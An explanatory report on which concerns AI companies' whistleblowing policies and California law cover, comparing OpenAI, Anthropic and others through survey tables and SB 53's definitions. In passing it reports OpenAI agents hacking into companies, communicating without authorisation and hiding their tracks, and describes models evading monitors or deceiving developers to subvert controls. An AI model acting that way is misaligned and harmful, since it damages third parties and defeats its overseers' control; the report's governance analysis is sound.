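# Which concerns an AI company's whistleblowing policy should cover

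## What does the scope of a whistleblowing policy decide?

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger that one learned of from the inside, usually as an employee. The report may go to a manager, a compliance office, the board, a regulator or the press. A whistleblowing policy is a company's written rules for how staff report a concern, who handles it and what protection the reporter gets. Some companies use a milder title, such as OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. According to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry), a policy should also state how independent and competent the recipients of reports are, and when the reporter can expect an answer.

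A whistleblowing policy's material scope is the range of subjects people can report under it. Its personal scope is who may report and who is protected, which may or may not include contractors and former staff. An internal channel is any route for reporting inside the company, such as a compliance team, a named officer or an anonymous hotline.

Retaliation is harm that someone suffers because they raised a concern. It includes dismissal and demotion, and the current version of OpenAI's policy (2026) also counts a pattern of deliberately isolating a person. Policies commonly protect only reports made in good faith, meaning that the reporter honestly believes what they report. Some require slightly more, such as OpenAI's, whose definition requires a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention. This comes close to the legal test of "reasonable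 cause to believe", which is met if the known facts would lead a reasonable person to the same belief. Under any of these versions, reporters who turn out to be wrong can keep the protection unless they knew that what they reported was false.

Material scope raises few difficulties for fraud or bribery, because the law already forbids both. Severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are different because the companies that build these models set many of the written limits themselves. These limits appear in safety frameworks, which are published commitments on how a company will test for severe risks and limit them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* traces part of its approach to a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that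 evaluates AI systems.

Some dangers may not be covered by any rule. The standard example is loss of control, when an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and they cannot readily stop or correct it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a step in this direction in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches) hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. An employee who notices early signs of such behaviour in a test may have no broken rule to report.

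### Acceptance, investigation and protection

Saying that a policy "covers" a concern can mean that the company accepts reports about it, that someone has a duty to look into those reports, or that the reporter is protected against retaliation. These are easy to confuse because they usually go together. An employee who reports bribery through the hotline, for example, can normally expect all three. But when a concern involves no breach of a rule, a policy may provide some of them without the others.

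A researcher at OpenAI in late 2024 might think that a new model's launch date leaves too little time to test whether the model resists correction. OpenAI (2024), in the first version of its policy that it published, described reportable AI safety matters as violations of laws, regulation or company policies. If no law requires the test and no company policy fixes how long it should take, the launch date is not such a violation. The researcher could still report the worry, because OpenAI also accepted concerns about business or policy decisions, expressly including product launches.

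After that, the researcher gets much less than a colleague who alleges misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI committed to a fair, accurate and timely investigation, and to escalating certain categories to the board's audit committee. Concerns about decisions went to the teams responsible for the subject, which for a launch date may well mean the people who chose it. OpenAI also said it would review every concern, but nobody independent of the decision had to do the review.

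The text is less clear about protection. OpenAI wrote that it tolerates no retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which, taken literally, includes the researcher. But as AIWI points out, internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies also usually employ people at will, which leaves management almost free to dismiss them. A statute may protect a colleague who reports financial irregularities, but probably not the researcher. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the policy analyst Iskander Haykel doubted that protections based on breaches of existing law would easily cover people with concerns about catastrophic AI risk. The researcher's report has passed the test of acceptance, but it has failed the other two in any form the researcher could rely on.

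California law has since begun to protect certain reports of catastrophic danger. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

OpenAI has also changed its policy, but in a different way. In the January 2026 version, the company accepts a much wider class of safety concerns and extends its promise of no retaliation to them, but says the review that follows is not a formal investigation. This may be reasonable, because an investigator tries to establish whether someone broke a rule, and a disputed judgement about risk may not involve any wrongdoing. OpenAI says it aims to find out whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information, which is arguably the better question to ask about a launch date. Still, a company that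 says it "covers" safety concerns tells outsiders little unless it specifies whether it means accepting those concerns, protecting the people who raise them, or formally investigating them.

The distinction also affects how broad a policy should be, because accepting a report, investigating it and protecting the person who made it place different demands on a company. Accepting a report takes little effort. Investigating it takes time from people with the technical knowledge to judge it, who may be the same people whose work is in question. Protection restricts what managers may do about an employee who may simply be mistaken and persistent. So a company could reasonably accept almost any concern but formally investigate only a shorter list. It is less clear that it could also limit protection to that list, since few people would use a channel that accepts their concern but leaves them exposed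 to retaliation for raising it.

### Five kinds of concern

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has surveyed the companies on which concerns their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover. It asked for the winter 2025 edition of its index, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that December, and it repeated the question for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Apart from "none of the above", companies could choose among five answers, and between them these mark out most of the ground:

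- Breaches of law: violations of the laws and regulations that apply to the company.
- Framework violations: conduct that breaks the company's own public safety framework, such as the release of a model before the tests that the framework calls for.
- Concerns without a violation: in the Institute's words, "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies", with loss-of-control scenarios as the named instance.
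- Suppression of safety work: pressure to compromise safety standards or to suppress safety concerns. A manager who asks an evaluator to soften a finding would fall here.
- Misleading statements to outsiders: misleading communication about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, and gaps between what a company claims in public and what it does inside.

These concerns differ in what the recipient of a report can check them against. For a breach of law or a framework violation, the recipient can compare the facts with a text, though frameworks are often vague. For a misleading statement, the recipient can compare what the company told outsiders with what it knew. Suppression is harder to judge because there is no sharp line between a manager pressuring an evaluator and disagreeing with her. When a concern involves no violation, the recipient has no such standard and has to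 judge the danger itself. The only limit in the Institute's wording is the word "credible", which the survey doesn't define.

The categories also overlap a good deal. A manager who orders a team to skip a safety test is engaging in suppression, and is also violating the framework if it requires that test. A false statement to a regulator may well break the law too. A policy with a narrow list will therefore cover some conduct in the other categories, when that conduct also breaks a written rule. How much it covers depends on how many written rules there are and how precise they are. It will reliably miss honest worries about dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, and most of the disagreement over scope is about those worries.

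A tick in the survey mostly shows that a company accepts reports about that kind of concern. The Institute asked separately about the independence of investigations and about who is protected from retaliation, but it did not ask companies to break those answers down by kind of concern. A company could truthfully tick all five boxes while formally investigating reports in only two of those categories. When the Institute grades policies, it treats covering violations of law and of the code of conduct as the minimum, and favours further broad categories provided that staff can still tell which concerns are covered.

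### How the question arose

Scope became a public issue in 2024 through the agreements that OpenAI had its staff sign. The Future of Life Institute's index records public disputes over non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, and equity-clawback clauses, which let a company take back shares or options that a person has already earned. In July of that year, according to Transformer, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Clauses of this kind matter for scope because they apply regardless of subject. A ban on disparagement covers criticism of a safety decision as well as gossip, and an exception for reports of crime does not protect a critic who alleges no crime.

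The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), dated 4 June 2024, argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is lacking. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, six of them without giving their names. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The letter said ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

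They asked the companies for four commitments, each of them framed around "risk-related" concerns, criticism or information and none around violations:

- The company makes and enforces no agreement that bars risk-related criticism, and does not punish it by touching pay or equity that a person has already earned.
- It provides a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
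- It supports open criticism, so that staff may raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

On the last point the signatories made a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, they accepted, people should use it first.

Hilton and colleagues never defined "risk-related". Their examples range from entrenched inequality and misinformation to the loss of control of autonomous AI systems and human extinction, so the term could cover nearly any objection to what an AI company does. This would be a weakness in a draft policy, though the letter was probably not meant as one. Its demands address two of the three functions of scope. The signatories wanted channels that would accept their concerns and, above all, protection for raising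 them, but none of the four commitments obliges anyone to investigate.

OpenAI published its policy four months later, in October 2024. It had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April (OpenAI, 2026). The policy's scope only partly addressed the letter's concerns. Staff could raise objections to the company's decisions, but the policy counted only violations as AI safety matters, a limit the signatories had objected to.

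Outsiders could not make that comparison at the other companies, because the policies were not public. In the summer of 2025 AIWI began a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to change this. The campaign asked companies for two levels of openness. For Level 1, a company publishes its policy and most of the underlying documents, such as a safety framework. The policy must define the wrongdoing it covers and state clearly that it gives people rights they can enforce individually. For Level 2, the company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. Of the six companies that AIWI rated, only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2. The ratings measure only transparency, so a company could score well with a narrow or weak policy.

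AIWI's case for publishing whistleblowing policies rests partly on interviews with current and former insiders. It reports that a large share of them did not know or understand their company's system. AIWI gives no figures and is campaigning for a cause, so the finding is suggestive at most. But the argument for publication does not depend much on it, because staff can hardly tell whether a worry about loss of control is reportable if they have never seen the list of covered concerns. Anthropic has since published its own policy.

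Executives have reasons for caution. Transformer says that wide whistleblowing could make a company unmanageable and could give staff a licence to release trade secrets. The second concern came up at OpenAI in autumn 2026, when the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reported that they allege OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property.

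No public evidence shows who is right. Even if Balesni's account is accurate, a longer list of reportable subjects might not have helped him, because OpenAI's protection for reports outside the company covers reports to public authorities, not to a nonprofit evaluator.

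## Which concerns do AI companies' policies cover now?

Among the large AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, outsiders have to rely on codes of conduct, short public statements and the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. OpenAI's published policy now covers much more than breaches of rules. Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), although the company says its internal rules cover much more.

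### OpenAI's move from violations to risks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed nine examples of what staff might report, including fraud, harassment, leaks, misuse of customer data and conflicts of interest. Only one example was about AI safety, and it covered only violations. The list ended with a catch-all for other kinds of violations. OpenAI called the list non-exhaustive and told staff to speak up when in doubt, so they could also raise concerns that weren't on it.

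AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts the breadth of that first text as a strength, since it covered suspected violations of both the law and the employee handbook. But it also lists "confusing material scope" among seven priority problems, because staff could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation. Transformer was harsher and wondered how much of the document was public relations, given that OpenAI had published it after a damaging public row.

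On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page text with one of thirteen pages. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reportable matters into Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. Misconduct means conduct that violates law, regulation or OpenAI policy, or that presents a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society. The reporter does not have to allege a breach of anything. OpenAI gives seven examples:

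- a failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework
- a model whose unsafe, biased or misleading outputs could do harm
- product features that people could use to spread misinformation, invade privacy or commit fraud
- gaps in alignment work, in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or in the process before a launch
- safeguards that are too weak for a danger the company already knows about
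- new dangers that appear as models become more capable
- poor control of data, poor monitoring or poor safety rules for a rollout

The list now includes gaps in a launch process, which would cover the concern of the researcher who thought in 2024 that a launch date left too little time for testing.

OpenAI's definition has no severity threshold. The introduction refers to a "serious" health or safety risk, but the definition omits that word, so a chatbot's biased answer and a model that evades its monitors both qualify. OpenAI does not name loss of control. The examples on alignment, new capabilities and monitoring leave little doubt that it is covered, but employees have to infer this.

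OpenAI narrows this class mainly by preferring ordinary discussion. It asks staff to raise AI Safety Concerns that discussion and collaboration are failing to address. It also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI writes, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. Formally, anyone may still escalate a concern at any time, either to the Compliance team or through the anonymous hotline, though a cautious employee could read this guidance as a request to hold back.

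The revision makes framework violations harder to classify. In 2024 OpenAI listed violations of its AI safety policies whether or not they were intentional. The new list of Misconduct includes only *intentional* violations of those policies, and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is now listed under AI Safety Concerns, which OpenAI reviews without a formal investigation. If a team skips a required test because it misread the framework, a colleague who reports this is, on the most natural reading, raising an AI Safety Concern and not alleging Misconduct. One could argue that the report does allege Misconduct, since the general definition still covers any conduct that violates OpenAI policy. Either way, the distinction is hard for reporters to apply, because they will often know that the team skipped the test but not why.

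OpenAI counts conduct that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace as Misconduct, even if no rule forbids it. Oddly, it puts a model that endangers people outside the workplace in the other class.

Two of the five categories in the Institute's survey are hard to find in OpenAI's policy. One is suppression of safety work. The closest provision is the definition of retaliation, which includes adverse action meant to discourage people from raising concerns. The policy doesn't list pressure to limit safety work as a concern of its own, so an evaluator whose manager tells her to cut a test short, without any threat, would have to report a gap in the testing or launch process.

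OpenAI's policy also doesn't list misleading statements by the company. The word "misleading" in its examples refers to what a model produces. A false statement to a regulator would presumably qualify as a breach of law, but an exaggerated safety claim in a blog post might not. A country appendix gives staff in Ireland slightly broader coverage than staff in California by adding the wrongdoings that Irish law recognises, including actions that endanger health or safety and attempts to conceal them.

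The list of reportable Misconduct also includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels. This bears on the dispute over the three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. A researcher may raise almost any worry about a model inside the company, but colleagues are supposed to report a researcher who takes the same worry, with confidential details, to an outside safety organisation.

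AIWI judged that the new class of AI Safety Concerns partly resolves the confusion over scope. By its count, OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the criticism arrived, so it is unclear how much the criticism influenced the changes. AIWI also called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but the only other published policy was Anthropic's. The remaining gaps AIWI saw were more about enforceability, independence and appeals than about which concerns the policy covers. Its assessment was preliminary, and the Institute's July 2026 index still cites the January text.

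### Anthropic's narrow text and its wider internal policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The policy covers suspected noncompliance with the RSP, while Anthropic handles other breaches of law and other misconduct under policies that it had not made public. The published policy therefore doesn't cover embezzlement, or a worry about a model if no clause of the RSP addresses it. AIWI's main reservation was that the policy is partial, as the title of its response indicates (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). AIWI found the relation between the policies "a bit confusing" and wanted to clarify it before a fuller evaluation, but it credited Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

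Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. According to its answers to the Future of Life Institute, the revision added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about a possible RSP violation. The informal route is probably more useful than it seems, because frameworks are often vague and an employee may not know whether a clause applies. However, it still covers only possible violations of the RSP.

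This ties the whistleblowing policy's scope to a document that Anthropic often rewrites. Anthropic aligned the February revision with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Whenever the company adds or removes a commitment there, it also changes what staff can report under the published whistleblowing policy, even if the text of that policy stays the same.

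Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a web page on its voluntary commitments (updated 23 July 2026), describes a second safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to comply with California's SB 53 and similar rules. It covers risks including cyber offence and loss of control. The published reporting policy, as AIWI describes it, covers only the RSP. Anthropic's internal policies would presumably cover a breach of the compliance framework, as a breach of law or company rules, but an outsider can't confirm this.

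In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, Anthropic still described its broader policy as internal. It said the policy "broadly covers potential violations of law, company policies, and our standards". Everything on that list is a kind of violation, though "standards" could cover a lot. In the same survey, Anthropic ticked the box for credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. The internal text may well contain a clause for such concerns, but Anthropic did not mention one in its one-sentence summary.

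The hub offers a clue to where such a worry would go. Anthropic describes three channels there:

- an emergency system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services
- a general forum in which staff share concerns and suggest safety improvements
- an anonymous channel specifically for potential violations of its commitments under the RSP

An early sign of loss of control that doesn't break an RSP commitment seems to belong in the forum. Anthropic writes that confidentiality protections in all three channels let employees raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but it mentions anonymity only for the RSP channel. A researcher who thinks that senior colleagues are misjudging a danger may hesitate to say so in a forum for suggestions, particularly if posts there show the author's name. However, Anthropic claimed in the survey that its whistleblowing policy in general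 allows anonymous reporting, so the internal policy may provide a better route than those described on the hub.

### What the other companies have made public

In its survey answers for the winter 2025 index, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and linked to Google's Code of Conduct. The Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) nevertheless lists the company as having no public-facing policy, though the Code does give employees and the extended workforce channels for concerns and a promise of no retaliation. The passage that the Institute links to has the heading "What If I Have a Code-Related Question or Concern?". Because a code of conduct sets rules for how employees behave, it suits reports of misbehaviour better than worries about a model that everyone built according to the rules. Google DeepMind also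 mentioned several internal policies that cover whistleblowing, which may deal with such worries, but outsiders cannot check.

Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is available only to its personnel. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing further protocols for reports of noncompliance with its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and of any specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. The second category would extend coverage beyond violations, though only to the gravest dangers. Its wording closely follows California's SB 53, so Meta may be adding only what the state requires.

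In that survey, Meta ticked all five categories as explicitly covered, including framework violations. Its existing policy may already cover these violations, with the new protocols only adding another way to report them, or Meta may have counted rules it had not finished writing. Outsiders can't tell which, but the difference matters to a Meta employee who wants to report a framework violation today.

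xAI has published far less. It has stated that its employees have protections for raising concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An imminent threat need not involve a broken rule, so this goes beyond breaches of law. But it applies only to reports to government, and a slow weakening of human oversight over a model would hardly count as imminent.

The French developer Mistral says it has a formalised whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report potential issues or fraud concerns. AIWI rates a bare statement that a policy exists at Level 0 of its transparency scale, because it gives outsiders nothing to evaluate.

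The Chinese companies have published little about whistleblowing. Under Alibaba's Code of Ethics, staff should report violations of the law, the Code or related group policies to a Compliance Officer. These are ordinary corporate concerns, and the Future of Life Institute reports none about AI. The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### The survey answers against the texts

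Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' answers for the winter 2025 index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five categories. OpenAI ticked all except misleading statements. xAI ticked only breaches of law, and Z.ai preferred not to answer the whistleblowing questions.

The answers had changed little by the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI ticked the same boxes as before, and Meta, which had no answers in the December edition, ticked all five. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes and skipped the section. xAI did not respond to the new survey, and its 2025 answer may be out of date because SpaceX bought the company in February.

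The table shows these answers alongside published policies, codes and statements. "Text" means that one of these documents covers the category, and "part" means that it does so only to a limited extent. "Survey" means that the company ticked the category in its latest answers. A dash means that there is no sign of coverage in either source.

| Company | Breaches of law | Framework violations | Concerns without a violation | Suppression of safety work | Misleading statements |
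|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text; survey | Text; survey | Text; survey | Text (part); survey | – |
| Anthropic | Survey | Text; survey | Text (part); survey | Survey | Survey |
| Google DeepMind | Text (part); survey | Survey | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| Meta | Text (part); survey | Survey | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| xAI | Survey | – | Text (part) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | Text | – | – | – | – |
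| Mistral | Text (part) | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these entries involve judgement. Google and Meta get "part" for breaches of law because their codes of conduct provide channels for general concerns, Anthropic because of the forum its hub describes, and xAI because of its sentence on imminent threats. Conduct in an empty or partly filled cell may also be reportable under another heading. For example, a misleading safety report at Anthropic might well violate the RSP, which has rules on risk reports and their external review.

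OpenAI provides the only good test of how far to trust entries that rest on a survey answer alone, because its whole policy was already public when it answered the 2025 survey. Its answers were more generous than the policy's text. OpenAI said that the policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that may violate no specific policy, but the 2024 text then in force defined AI safety concerns as violations. That text did accept concerns about business and policy decisions, including launches, and whoever answered the survey may have had that passage in mind, but "explicitly" overstates what it covers. OpenAI also ticked pressure to compromise safety standards, which had even less support in the text, since the policy covered retaliation but not pressure to weaken a test.

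A charitable explanation is that OpenAI may have answered with the draft in mind, since it was rewriting the policy at about that time. But this points to another weakness of the survey. OpenAI gave the same four answers before and after a revision that greatly widened its definition of a safety concern, so two companies with identical answers could have very different policies.

The companies may also have read the question differently from one another. OpenAI seems to have ticked only the categories its policy names. It left misleading statements unticked, although some of them would break the law and so be reportable anyway. A company with the same policy could tick every box if it asked itself whether it would accept such a report. So xAI's single tick might reflect either a very narrow policy or a very literal reading of the question.

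The survey also asked how independently the whistleblowing function can investigate. OpenAI answered that the function can start and conduct investigations on its own, even into senior management. That answer can be true for Misconduct even though, under OpenAI's policy, a report about a dangerous model leads to no formal investigation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI gave the same answer, but readers cannot tell whether their policies make a similar exception without seeing the full texts.

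The answers do have some value because they commit the company publicly, and any employee with access to the internal policy can check them against it. Publishing a plainly false tick would therefore be risky, so Google DeepMind's and Meta's policies probably contain something on the categories the companies ticked. An employee at either company could also cite the answer if a manager claimed that a concern about loss of control was outside the policy.

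### The Institute's scores for material scope

The Future of Life Institute also scores each policy from 0 to 10 for a "broad but clear" material scope. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives the scores for the winter 2025 index, and the 2026 index updates them with evidence the Institute collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Main evidence listed in 2026 |
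|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 10 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 8 | 9 | Survey answers |
| Meta | 5 | 9 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 | Published RSP reporting policy |
| xAI | 7 | 7 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 7 | 7 | Code of Ethics |
| Mistral | not graded | 2 | None listed |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | None |

OpenAI's higher score makes sense because its new definition is much broader and comes with examples. The other score changes are weaker evidence about the policies. Google DeepMind gained a point in a period for which it reported no changes, which suggests that a one-point difference means little. Meta gained four points after it answered the survey, but its policy may have been much the same all along, since the Future of Life Institute can score only the information it has and gives 0 where it has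 none.

Anthropic lost a point after it published a policy, most likely because the Institute could then grade the text itself, which covers only the RSP. If so, a company can score better on scope by ticking boxes about an internal policy than by publishing a narrow one, which is an unfortunate incentive even though the Institute rewards publication elsewhere in its index.

xAI's 7 looks strange next to Anthropic's. xAI claimed to cover one category and Anthropic all five. The criterion combines breadth with clarity, however, and "breaches of law" is at least a clear limit. For the question of whether staff can report a danger that no rule addresses, this makes the combined score a poor guide. The Institute's separate scores for AI-specific provisions are more informative. In 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta 10 each for covering poor risk management and inadequate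 security, and gave xAI 0. For reports that a company deceives evaluators or hides the results of safety tests, OpenAI got 2 and the other three got 10. At Google DeepMind and Meta, those tens appear to rest mostly on what the companies told the Institute.

The Future of Life Institute calls Meta's scores reasonable but "undermined" by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

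## Which concerns does the law protect?

An employee who fears retaliation will want to know what a court would enforce, whatever the company's policy promises. For most staff at frontier AI companies, this depends on California law, because most of the companies have their headquarters there. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, but none for AI.

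### Violations of law in California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, employers may not stop employees from disclosing suspected violations or retaliate against them for doing so. This protection covers disclosures to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation.

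Under section 1102.5, an engineer who tells her manager has the same protection as one who calls the attorney general, but the information must point to a violation of some law. Before SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI gave the example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids this, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

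Judges have also created a doctrine that generally forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy. It often protects whistleblowing that improves public safety, but even with a lawyer's help, an employee often can't predict whether a court would apply it to her case.

California treats workplace dangers differently. CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*, a notice to university staff, lists unsafe working conditions and practices alongside violations of law. This may explain why OpenAI's policy counts workplace dangers as Misconduct but not dangers from a model. The distinction makes sense in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly staff, but it suits a frontier AI company badly because most of the people a model could endanger don't work there.

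### What SB 53 adds

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 also affects whistleblowing indirectly, by creating new duties whose breach any employee may report under section 1102.5. Staff can now report that a developer has made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, has failed to report a critical safety incident, or, if it is a large developer, has broken its own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees previously had no protection for correcting a company's claims about its framework. California law therefore lets employees report some exaggerated safety claims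 that OpenAI's policy does not list, although SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The law also protects some reports that allege no violation. Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, covers employees who report that a developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. An earlier draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and the Institute for Law & AI criticised it because it would probably have left individual non-disclosure agreements in force.

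### The definition of catastrophic risk

How far section 1107.1 reaches depends mostly on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) will contribute materially to a harm that meets these conditions:

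- **Size:** the harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- **Single incident:** all of that harm arises from one incident.
- **Kind of conduct:** in that incident, the model does at least one of the following. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

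The definition excludes risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The threshold is lower than the 100 deaths or serious injuries in the earlier draft, but the Institute for Law & AI still calls it unprecedented, noting that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. Estimating the harm may be a bigger difficulty for employees, because an evaluator can often tell that a model has done something alarming but can much less often estimate how many people it might hurt. However, the law only requires the risk to be foreseeable and material, not likely, so a small chance of a very large disaster could qualify.

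The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates. The Institute gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives, but through separate channels and at different times. Legal 500 mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions and contribute to mental health crises. Even if such a chatbot harmed thousands of people, the harm would be hard to describe as one incident, and the conduct would probably not be one of the kinds the law lists.

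The list of conduct also leaves out some serious dangers, such as a model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives, or one that carries out a huge cyberattack at a human's direction. The list is more helpful for loss of control, since it includes evading control even when no crime is involved. A model that slips past its monitors and then does nothing harmful has evaded control, but this counts as a catastrophic risk only if it foreseeably and materially risks harm on the required scale.

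The law might not have protected an employee who warned of worse incidents after OpenAI's agents hacked into companies in the summer of 2026. The agents had arguably evaded OpenAI's control, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that this behaviour could lead to more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The employee could argue that agents that had attacked companies might attack a hospital or a power grid next, but OpenAI could reply that this is speculation.

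Section 1107.1 also requires that the catastrophic risk result in a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An AI system's autonomous theft of $2 billion would meet the definition of catastrophic harm, but might not endanger anyone's health or safety. The word "specific" could also exclude many concerns from alignment research. For example, a worry that the next generation of models will be hard to correct may be well founded, but it is less specific than a warning about a leaking valve.

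Employees have a better chance of protection after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The developer must report any such incident involving one of its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has failed to do so can report this as a violation of law.

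But this route misses many early warnings. Deception does not count as an incident if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is how researchers often find it. Other forms of loss of control count only once they have caused death or bodily injury. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the law for requiring reports of incidents without protecting people who warn, even internally, that one might happen. The law protects such a warning only if it meets the test for catastrophic danger.

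### Who may report a danger, and how sure they must be

Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It could therefore protect an evaluator who warns about a danger that breaks no law, but not a product engineer who gives the same warning.

It is unclear who belongs to this group. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks, while a broad one would include much of the information-security staff, because theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can be a critical safety incident. The Institute thinks the group probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but courts may have to decide. It sees one advantage in the limit, since people who work on these risks are likely to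 make better-informed reports.

The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and the Institute for Law & AI called its coverage of people close to ideal. In the final law, legislators lowered the casualty threshold but protected fewer people.

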